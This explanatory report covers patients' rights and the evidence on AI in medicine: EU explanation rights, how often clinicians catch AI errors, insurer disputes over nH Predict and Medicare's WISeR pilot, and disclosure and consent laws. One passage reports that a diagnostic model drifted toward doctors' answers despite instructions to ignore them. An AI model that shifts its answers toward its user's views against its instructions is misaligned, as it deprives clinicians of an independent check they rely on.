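Patients in the European Union have two overlapping rights to an explanation. The older one comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. The regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such a decision is allowed, the patient can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, it also requires the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

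The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has read these rights broadly in two cases about credit. In the SCHUFA case (December 2023), it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could cover a medical score that an insurer almost always follows, even when an employee signs the letter. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. That kind of explanation would have helped the stroke patient.

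The EU's AI Act contains a newer right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on a system's output, so an insurer cannot avoid it just by having a person make the final choice. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

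Article 86 covers only part of medicine because it applies only to systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The medical uses on that list, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are deciding eligibility for public services, including healthcare; assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance; and emergency triage. Many AI medical devices are instead classed as high-risk through product-safety law, as RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains. A system that recommends a drug dose could therefore be high-risk without giving the patient a right under Article 86. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system can also avoid being classed as high-risk if it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision.

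The stroke patient's rights would depend on whether her insurer was public or private. Article 86 would probably cover a refusal by a public insurer. It might not cover one by a private insurer, because the entry on health insurance mentions risk assessment and pricing but not refusals to pay for treatment. She might then have to use the GDPR and show that software had made the decision or that staff had relied heavily on its score.

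It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, does not postpone Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the law does not address keep their original dates. On this reading, the right already applies. But the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so a hospital could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules take effect.

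If a system is in use before the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social ministry, points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Evidence that a system treats groups unfairly has to come from other sources. Developers of high-risk systems will have to document what a system optimises for, its test results and its accuracy for particular groups. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain these documents through the market regulator when their work requires it. Patients cannot obtain them under that provision, so the stroke patient would have to persuade one of these bodies to investigate.

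## Whether human review catches errors

An explanation helps a patient only after a decision has gone against her. A more common safeguard is to have a clinician approve each of the AI system's outputs before it takes effect. This protects patients better when the clinician catches more of the system's mistakes and changes fewer of its correct outputs.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

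e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases with e at 5 per cent, and the reviewer overturns 3 per cent of correct outputs.

| | Reviewer catches 60% of errors | Reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 50 |
| Errors she misses | 20 | 35 |
| Correct outputs she overturns | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Errors after review | 48.5 | 63.5 |

The better reviewer reads 1,000 cases and leaves the total almost where it was. The weaker one makes it worse.

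Review lowers the error rate only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, which means that

d / f > (1 − e) / e.

A more accurate system is harder for a human reviewer to improve on. If the system's error rate is 5 per cent, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

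Errors seldom do equal harm, so comparing the number caught with the number created is not enough. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a needless override, review is worthwhile when k × e × d exceeds (1 − e)f. The weaker reviewer catches 15 errors and creates 28.5, so her review still does more good than harm if k is about 2 or more. Values that high are often realistic. For example, when a physician holds up a blood thinner renewal to ask for a kidney test, a needless override briefly delays the renewal, whereas a missed error could cause a serious bleed.

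### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers can measure d by planting errors in AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

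In another experiment, 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that four drafts contained errors and that at least 13 of the doctors missed each one. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, adds that the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

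In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 dermatology doctors answer multiple-choice questions alone, then give a final answer after seeing the answer and sources from a retrieval system called CORA. Across 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But the paper's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, and that the doctors' final answer was right in only 31 of those 92.

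| Reviewers | Share of wrong AI outputs they got right in the end |
|---|---|
| 27 radiologists, by experience | 20% to 46% |
| 20 primary care doctors, by error | 25% to 35% |
| 46 dermatology doctors | 34% |

A catch rate near 30 per cent is therefore more realistic for tasks like these than 60 per cent. Some of the missed errors occur in hard cases that the doctors would have got wrong anyway. Automation bias explains much of the rest, as the radiologists' results show most clearly.

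AI training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors probably lowered scores on the three affected cases by more than the average difference, since the other three recommendations were sound.

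Doctors may catch more errors in daily work than in these experiments, because they may take more care with a real patient than with a written case. But between a fifth and a half of the outputs in most of these studies were wrong, and a doctor who sees only one error in 50 may stop looking for them. Evidence from working clinics is scarce. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors' notes looked the same whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look the same if the doctors had paid the chatbot little attention.

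### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

Most studies of human review compare doctors who have an AI system with doctors who do not. For delegation, the comparison with the system alone matters more, and doctors using the system often do no better than it does. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the doctors made 215 errors unaided and 128 with CORA's help, but accepting all of CORA's answers would have produced 92. The doctors caught a third of CORA's errors and rejected, or switched away from, about 10 per cent of its correct answers. With these rates, the formula gives an error rate of 17.4 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for CORA alone.

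*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 reasoned no better about diagnoses than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone did better than both groups. One suspected cause was that the doctors did not know how to question the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4 designed to address this by setting out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Among 70 physicians, scores rose from 75 per cent with ordinary resources to 82 per cent when the doctor answered first and 85 per cent when the model did. The paper gives the model's score alone as 87 per cent in the main results and 90 per cent in the abstract, and neither workflow's score differed significantly from the model's. The new design closed most of the gap between the doctors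 and the model, but the study did not show that adding a doctor improved on the model alone.

People also lose accuracy by trusting a system too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed 78 per cent of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. Reviewers like these have a high f. A meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that a clinician and an AI system together outperformed both the clinician alone and the system alone less often than expected.

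These results mean a hospital cannot assume that adding a person makes a system safer. But they don't show that hospitals should remove the doctor, because written cases give the system all the relevant facts, which takes away the doctor's main advantage at a bedside.

### Errors that reviewers do catch

Some kinds of review work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human checking cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of answers from Google's AMIE. They identified most of these and made fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. In a trial of an AI system for lung pathology, pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of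 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026)).

The difference probably lies in how easily a person can check the output. A doctor who took part in a conversation can tell when a note misreports it. One of AMIE's fabrications was a feature of the heart muscle that did not appear in the scan report, so a cardiologist could catch it by reading the report. A mammogram rating is harder to check because it is a matter of judgement, with no document to compare it against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Omissions are also hard to check, and they made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests.

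Showing the system's reasons or sources is a less reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, citations both helped and harmed. When CORA was right and the doctor wrong, doctors switched to CORA's answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it, compared with 34 per cent if they saw no support. When CORA was wrong and the doctor right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The last two samples are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but a source that seems to support a wrong answer may be worse than no source.

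Warnings about individual cases have shown more promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. A reviewer can use the light to decide where to spend her time, but it will stay green when all the models share a mistake.

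### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the task the longer they rely on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

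The doctors were experienced, so poor training alone does not explain the result. But the study was not randomised, and patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods. The task was also a visual search, so the effect on treatment decisions could be smaller or larger.

A hospital might accept some loss of skill among its staff if patients do better with the AI system. That loss is harder to accept when the same staff are supposed to catch the system's errors. In the example above, if the share of errors a reviewer catches falls from 60 to 30 per cent, review goes from nearly useless to harmful. The hospital also needs people who can manage when the software fails. Regular sessions without AI could preserve the skill and reveal any loss, but nobody has yet shown how many are needed.

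### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The doctors in these experiments wanted the right answer, but an insurer's reviewer works for a company that saves money when she refuses coverage. The best-documented dispute concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, uses it for members of Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run.

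Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the program in place of doctors to cut off care. In 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

UnitedHealth denies the allegation. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They send doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company says coordinators use nH Predict's estimates to plan discharges and to help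 set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to stay.

A prediction could affect care even if this account is true. If the program predicts a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, the prediction determines when the patient faces a possible refusal. The physician may judge her case fairly and still never see the patients whose predicted stay was longer. Targets could strengthen the effect, and the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length.

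The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusals of care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase cannot be attributed to the program alone, because naviHealth took over the reviewing at the same time. The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so this is not the error rate for all refusals. If the figure is accurate, though, the refusals that patients challenged were probably not reviewed carefully.

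The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over records on how coordinators and medical directors are paid and how their performance is evaluated, and on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. The employment records may be more useful than the code for judging the human review. The court has not decided whose account is right, and a later scheduling order allows a trial no earlier than December 2027.

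The time reviewers have matters as much as the targets they are given. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after an automated check, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process concerned payment after treatment and did not deny anyone care. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so both d and f in the formula are close to zero, and the error rate after review is almost the same as the system's.

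### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026. It then began the pilot mentioned earlier, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies review requests for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) explains that prior authorisation can reduce unnecessary treatment, which is a reasonable aim, but can also delay or block treatment that patients need.

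The payment terms are harder to defend. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays each company a share of the spending it averts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share is 10 per cent, a procedure costs $5,000, and patients win on appeal after one wrongful refusal in five. The company earns $500 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. Hanson reports that it loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, so a wrongful refusal still earns it $400 on average. CMS also cuts the pay of companies that score badly on quality, and HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) lists inappropriate decisions and high appeal rates among the grounds for penalties. How well these penalties work depends on their size and on whether anyone detects the mistakes.

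Formal appeals will not catch many errors. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a doctor can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting a claim, so the doctor must do the work without knowing whether Medicare will pay. Patients who cannot take that risk never appear in the appeal figures. Doctors can also resubmit a request or ask to speak to a reviewer, but both take time.

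Clinicians must review every refusal, but published figures do not show how often they disagree with the software. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, cites federal and company officials as saying that 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved on the first attempt. The other 38 per cent may include incomplete forms as well as refusals on medical grounds. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care.

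The evidence on delay is stronger. A report from Senator Cantwell's office, also a critic, gives figures from the University of Washington's medical system: approval of urgent requests went from one day to between 15 and 20, and approval of standard requests from three days to the same range. Letters from CMS, made public in October 2026 after a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, confirm that the agency saw serious problems. Hanson describes their contents:

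| Company and state | What CMS found | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three | Took full responsibility; said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a rushed start and technical faults that did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denial | None in the released records |
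| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension | None in the released records |

In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, written for the foundation, Cohen (2026) concludes from an earlier release that the pilot has caused widespread delays and denials, and mentions reports of harm to patients. The letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care, and they cover only the first three months. They do show that CMS supervised its contractors and threatened to withhold payment. But a 23-day wait for a letter delays treatment just as a refusal does, and requiring a clinician to review refusals does not prevent such waits.

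### Laws that reserve refusals to a clinician

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known law of this kind. It allows insurers to use AI to help process requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Patil and Hoadley note that a similar federal rule for Medicare Advantage requires a clinician to make the final decision on a refusal.

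Checking only refusals makes sense because a wrongful refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money, although an unnecessary operation can also injure the patient. The rule also lets the patient's doctor make the case to a named professional.

If a law only specifies who decides, an insurer can comply by having a clinician sign each refusal. UnitedHealth says physicians make every refusal, and CMS requires a clinician's review in WISeR, so both disputes are about how review works in practice, which such a law does little to change. California also specifies what the reviewer must consider, but it sets no minimum time per case and does not require insurers to test how many wrongful refusals their reviewers catch. InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims* reports that federal rules have required many insurers to publish approval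 and denial rates since March 2026, and that the share of refusals overturned on appeal is nearly twice as high at some insurers as at others. Such figures can help identify which insurers to examine, but they cannot show whether a reviewer carefully checked the cases and agreed with a good system or approved whatever appeared on her screen.

### Conditions for real review

If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check a record properly, checking 1,000 cases a week takes about 167 hours, which is more than four full-time reviewers can do. A company with only one full-time reviewer gives her less than two and a half minutes per case. Regulators can ask a company for its caseload, number of reviewers and time needed per check without seeing any software.

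The reviewer needs information independent of the system, so she must have the patient's record and not only the facts the system has selected. Relying on those facts was the weakness of physician review in Utah. Asking her to decide before she sees the output may help, but the doctors who used CORA did this and still gave up correct answers. The system's answer must also be independent of hers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model saw the doctor's answers before giving its own and showed signs of drifting towards them, despite instructions to ignore them.

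A reviewer should be able to override the system's decision immediately, without a supervisor's consent. Her pay and evaluation should not depend on how often she agrees with the system or how much money she saves. Her employer should not be paid or evaluated on these measures either, because it can influence her decisions through her caseload even if she receives no bonus.

A hospital or insurer can measure how often a reviewer catches errors by mixing planted ones into her ordinary work, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans. It must withdraw the planted errors before they affect a patient. If she catches 60 out of 100, her true rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The planted cases should include omissions and, for an insurer, refusals of care that independent doctors consider necessary. To estimate f, other clinicians can judge a sample of her overrides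 without knowing what she or the system decided. If the results show that she causes more harm than she prevents, the hospital could send her only the cases in which the system is least certain, and then measure again.

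## What patients must be told and may refuse

A clinician can check an AI system's output without the patient knowing. But consent law lets the patient refuse a treatment, however good the reasons for it. It is less clear whether she may also refuse to let an AI system help choose the treatment, or to let a developer use her records.

### Three separate permissions

Suppose a woman with an irregular heartbeat is deciding whether to take a blood thinner. Her doctor has used an AI system to estimate her risks of stroke and bleeding, and the clinic would like to send her record to the developer. She could agree to the drug, the use of AI or the sharing of her record, and refuse the other two.

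| Permission | What she needs to know | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| To take the drug | Her risks with and without it, and the alternatives | She goes without the drug |
| To let the AI system help choose | What it does, how well it works for patients like her, who checks it | Her doctor has to estimate the risks another way |
| To let the developer use her record | Who receives it, for what purpose and for how long | Her own treatment need not change |

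Permission to use data is the hardest to withdraw, because a developer can delete a patient's record but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from it. Clinics often gather such permissions in one long form that patients sign on arrival. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) calls this "front-door consent". Patients rarely read or understand the form, and their only alternative to signing is to go elsewhere.

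### The test of material information

Informed consent requires a doctor to disclose what is "material" to the patient's choice. Many courts treat information as material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. Other courts, including those of many American states, ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

The Australian version of the patient's test comes from *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992) and has two parts. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) describes them as a duty to warn the average patient unasked and a duty to respond to a particular patient's concerns. In that case, Maree Whitaker, who was almost blind in one eye, agreed to surgery on it after repeatedly asking about complications. Her surgeon did not mention a risk of about 1 in 14,000 that the operation would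 damage her good eye, and she lost her sight. The High Court held that he should have told her, because even a tiny risk mattered greatly to someone with one working eye.

A doctor can fail this test even if the treatment was right. Zhang recounts a Chinese case in which a patient's eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a fatty lump. The court found the hospital at fault, although its treatment was appropriate, because the patient had lost the chance to decide whether to take that risk.

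Few courts have applied these tests to AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) current consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases, though there are exceptions.

### An alert, a treatment plan and a prescription

Hospitals hardly need to tell each patient about a sepsis alert that runs in the background of every patient's record. The alert prompts a nurse to examine the patient, and usually neither of them can opt out. The patient then decides whether to accept antibiotics and fluids, a choice that depends on her condition and not on what prompted the examination. A general notice that the hospital uses such software is enough, provided staff answer truthfully if she asks.

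If a doctor gets a treatment plan from a chatbot, whether she should tell the patient depends on how she uses it. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen has compared an AI recommendation to a half-remembered lecture or a journal article, which doctors don't list for their patients. The comparison works if the doctor can justify the plan herself. Cohen thinks the duty to disclose is probably strongest when she lacks good grounds for believing the recommendation. Doctors may often lack such grounds, since in the experiments on human review they corrected only about a third of wrong outputs. Reasonable patients would want to know if their doctor was relying on a plan she couldn't justify.

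Patients clearly need to be told when an AI system prescribes autonomously. Most would assume that a clinician had approved the prescription, and some might prefer an appointment if they knew otherwise. They should be told that no clinician will check the prescription, what information the system lacks, such as recent blood tests, and how to reach a doctor. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets patients ask for a physician at any point, but they need this information to use that option sensibly.

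Patients can also agree in advance to a range of decisions. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced federal clearance for a language-model product that adjusts drug doses within limits the patient's clinician sets, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). A patient who knows the limits can consent to them once, much as insulin pump users do.

### Does disclosure protect patients?

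The basic case for disclosing AI use is that a patient cannot question or refuse what she does not know about. She may also know things the doctor does not, such as a family history missing from her record. Findley and colleagues (2020) argue that AI use is material because many patients would probably change their decisions if they knew about it.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley disagrees, arguing in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024) that patients' reactions cannot determine what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but that would not oblige doctors to reveal their sexuality. He also sees a double standard in asking doctors to warn patients of a system's biases when doctors don't disclose their own.

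His more important objection is that disclosure can shift responsibility to the patient. Suppose a hospital knows that its system often misjudges risk in older women and says so on the consent form. A 75-year-old woman who signs the form cannot test the system, while the hospital could have tested it, corrected it or stopped using it. The hospital may then treat her signature as an excuse. Spector-Bagdady and London likewise argue that consent cannot make up for weak evidence, and that a hospital should ask for it only after establishing that a tool is safe, effective and fair.

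This is a convincing argument against using disclosure in place of testing, but a hospital can do both. Hatherley's argument also covers only decision support, and he assumes that the clinician understands the values built into the system and makes her own judgement. Evidence of automation bias makes that assumption doubtful. The remedy is better review, but in the meantime the patient is entitled to know if the review is poor.

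### What people want to know

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. About 80 per cent wanted to know if a provider used AI to make a diagnosis, analyse scans or explain laboratory results, and 56 per cent wanted to know even if AI only scheduled appointments. Sixty-three per cent wanted more say over the use of AI in their care, and 46 per cent were not sure whether a provider had ever used it.

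Wanting to know is different from wanting to give permission. A national US survey in November 2025, described in the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare*, separated the two:

| Use of AI | Ask permission each time | Notify only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatments or diagnosing | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Writing notes and visit summaries | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Billing and scheduling | 45% | 39% | 16% |

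The share of respondents who wanted to be asked for permission was only nine percentage points lower for billing than for treatment. This suggests that many were expressing a general wariness of AI more than a view about which uses matter to a medical choice. They also didn't have to deal with the requests themselves, whereas a patient in hospital might face a dozen a day. Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. The polling firm Censuswide's *The Invisible Algorithm* reports that 84 per cent of UK adults want to know when AI has played a part in their diagnosis or treatment.

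Disclosure could reduce trust. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports that 60 per cent of US adults in one survey said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on AI. Michelle Mello and her colleagues warn that telling patients about every tool may overwhelm them and erode trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

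The effect may depend on what doctors disclose. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, describes an experiment in which 3,000 US adults judged varied imaginary medical visits. Better AI performance had the strongest link with trust. Respondents also favoured visits where a clinician was present, the AI was overseen, and its training data were described as representative. People may react differently when they are ill, but the result suggests that telling patients only that AI is used leaves out the information they care about most. The result also gives hospitals a reason to advertise good performance and keep quiet about bad performance, so a useful rule would specify which performance figures hospitals must disclose.

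### Disclosure laws in force

American laws mostly require a notice. The table draws on AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* (2025) and *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 649 (HB 475)* (2026), and Manatt Health's tracker for Maine and Colorado.

| Law and start date | What it requires | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
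| California AB 3030, January 2025 | A label on messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, and directions for reaching a person | No label if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message; billing and scheduling excluded |
| Texas SB 1188, September 2025 | Practitioners must disclose AI they use for diagnosis or to recommend treatment | Sets no wording or deadline |
| Texas HB 149, January 2026 | Providers must give a plain notice of AI by the date the service begins | Later notice allowed in emergencies; patients cannot sue under it |
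| Maine, July 2026 | Therapists must obtain consent before AI records or transcribes a session | Covers mental health professionals only |
| Louisiana Act 649, August 2026 | Clinicians must disclose AI transcription before the visit | No consent needed; violators are immune from civil liability unless grossly negligent or wilful |
| Colorado, August 2026 | Psychotherapists must obtain written consent before AI records or transcribes a session | Covers psychotherapy only |

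California's law does not require a label on an AI-drafted message that a doctor has read and reviewed, even if the review was poor. This exemption relies on doctors to catch errors, but in the experiment with 20 primary care doctors, they sent at least a third of the faulty AI drafts unedited.

The two Texas laws together reach furthest, but it is uncertain whether they apply to a sepsis alert. HB 149 applies when AI is "used in relation to" a treatment, yet the required notice tells people that they are interacting with an AI system, and nobody interacts with a background alert. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* says the duty applies when the patient interacts with the system. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says it could affect virtually any AI used in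 care. SB 1188 probably covers the alert if a clinician uses it to diagnose sepsis. Both laws would cover a chatbot's treatment plan on the broad reading.

The consent rules in Maine and Colorado protect the privacy of therapy sessions, so they fit the third permission in the first table better than the second. Maine therapists must explain how they will store and delete the data and whether anyone will use it for training. Arizona will go further from January 2027, when behavioural health professionals must obtain and document consent before any service that involves AI, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026).

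Other rules leave large gaps. Colorado's general law on automated decisions, which its legislature rewrote in May 2026, exempts most healthcare providers except when they use AI for employment decisions or to decide who qualifies for financial help. Manatt Health also reports that Minnesota and Alabama now require insurers to tell members that they use AI to review requests for care. These notices do not let members refuse the AI review. The European Union's right to an explanation does not let patients refuse either, because it applies to decisions already made.

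### Values hidden in a threshold

A patient who knows that her doctor used AI may still not know how the system turned a probability into advice. The rule for the sepsis drug also applies here, which is to treat when p > H / (H + B), where p is the chance of disease, B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating one who does not.

Two patients each have a 30 per cent chance that a growth is cancer. One badly wants to avoid missing a cancer, while the other minds needless surgery just as much.

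| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit compared with harm | B = 4H | B = H |
| Threshold | 20% | 50% |
| Average result of surgery, pB − (1 − p)H | 0.5H better | 0.4H worse |
| Right choice | Operate | Do not operate |

A system with a fixed threshold of 40 per cent would advise both patients against surgery. The first would get the wrong advice even though the system had estimated her risk correctly.

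Anyone who knows the threshold, t, can work out the values it implies, because H/B = t/(1 − t), where H is the harm of intervening unnecessarily and B is the benefit of intervening when necessary. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) uses an illustrative threshold of 80 per cent for investigating a possible cancer, which implies that an unnecessary investigation is four times as bad as a necessary one is good. Few patients would agree if the investigation were a simple scan.

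Real products contain similar choices. Hatherley cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments that lengthen life over those that preserve its quality. He points out that textbooks and doctors' advice also reflect values. But a doctor can change the advice when a patient says what she fears most, which a system with a fixed threshold can't do.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and her colleagues compare three designs. The first applies a fixed threshold and shows the doctor only the recommendation. The second sets each patient's threshold from a questionnaire about her attitude to risk. They prefer the third, which also shows the doctor the probability so that doctor and patient can choose the threshold together. Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University also preferred to keep the doctor involved.

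A design that relies on a doctor to adjust the treatment threshold doesn't work for an autonomous decision. But developers could find the range of risk thresholds at which reasonable patients would accept treatment. If the range runs from 20 to 50 per cent, all of these patients would refuse treatment at a risk of 10 per cent and accept it at 60 per cent. When the risk is between 20 and 50 per cent, the system should ask the patient about her priorities or send her to a clinician.

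### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

An unconscious patient cannot state her priorities or refuse the system. Doctors usually follow any instructions she left or ask a relative or other representative what she would have wanted, and in an emergency they may treat her without consent. According to Zhang, Chinese law lets a hospital's responsible officer approve urgent treatment if neither the patient nor a close relative can give a view. The Texas notice can go to a patient's representative, and Maine lets a representative consent for her.

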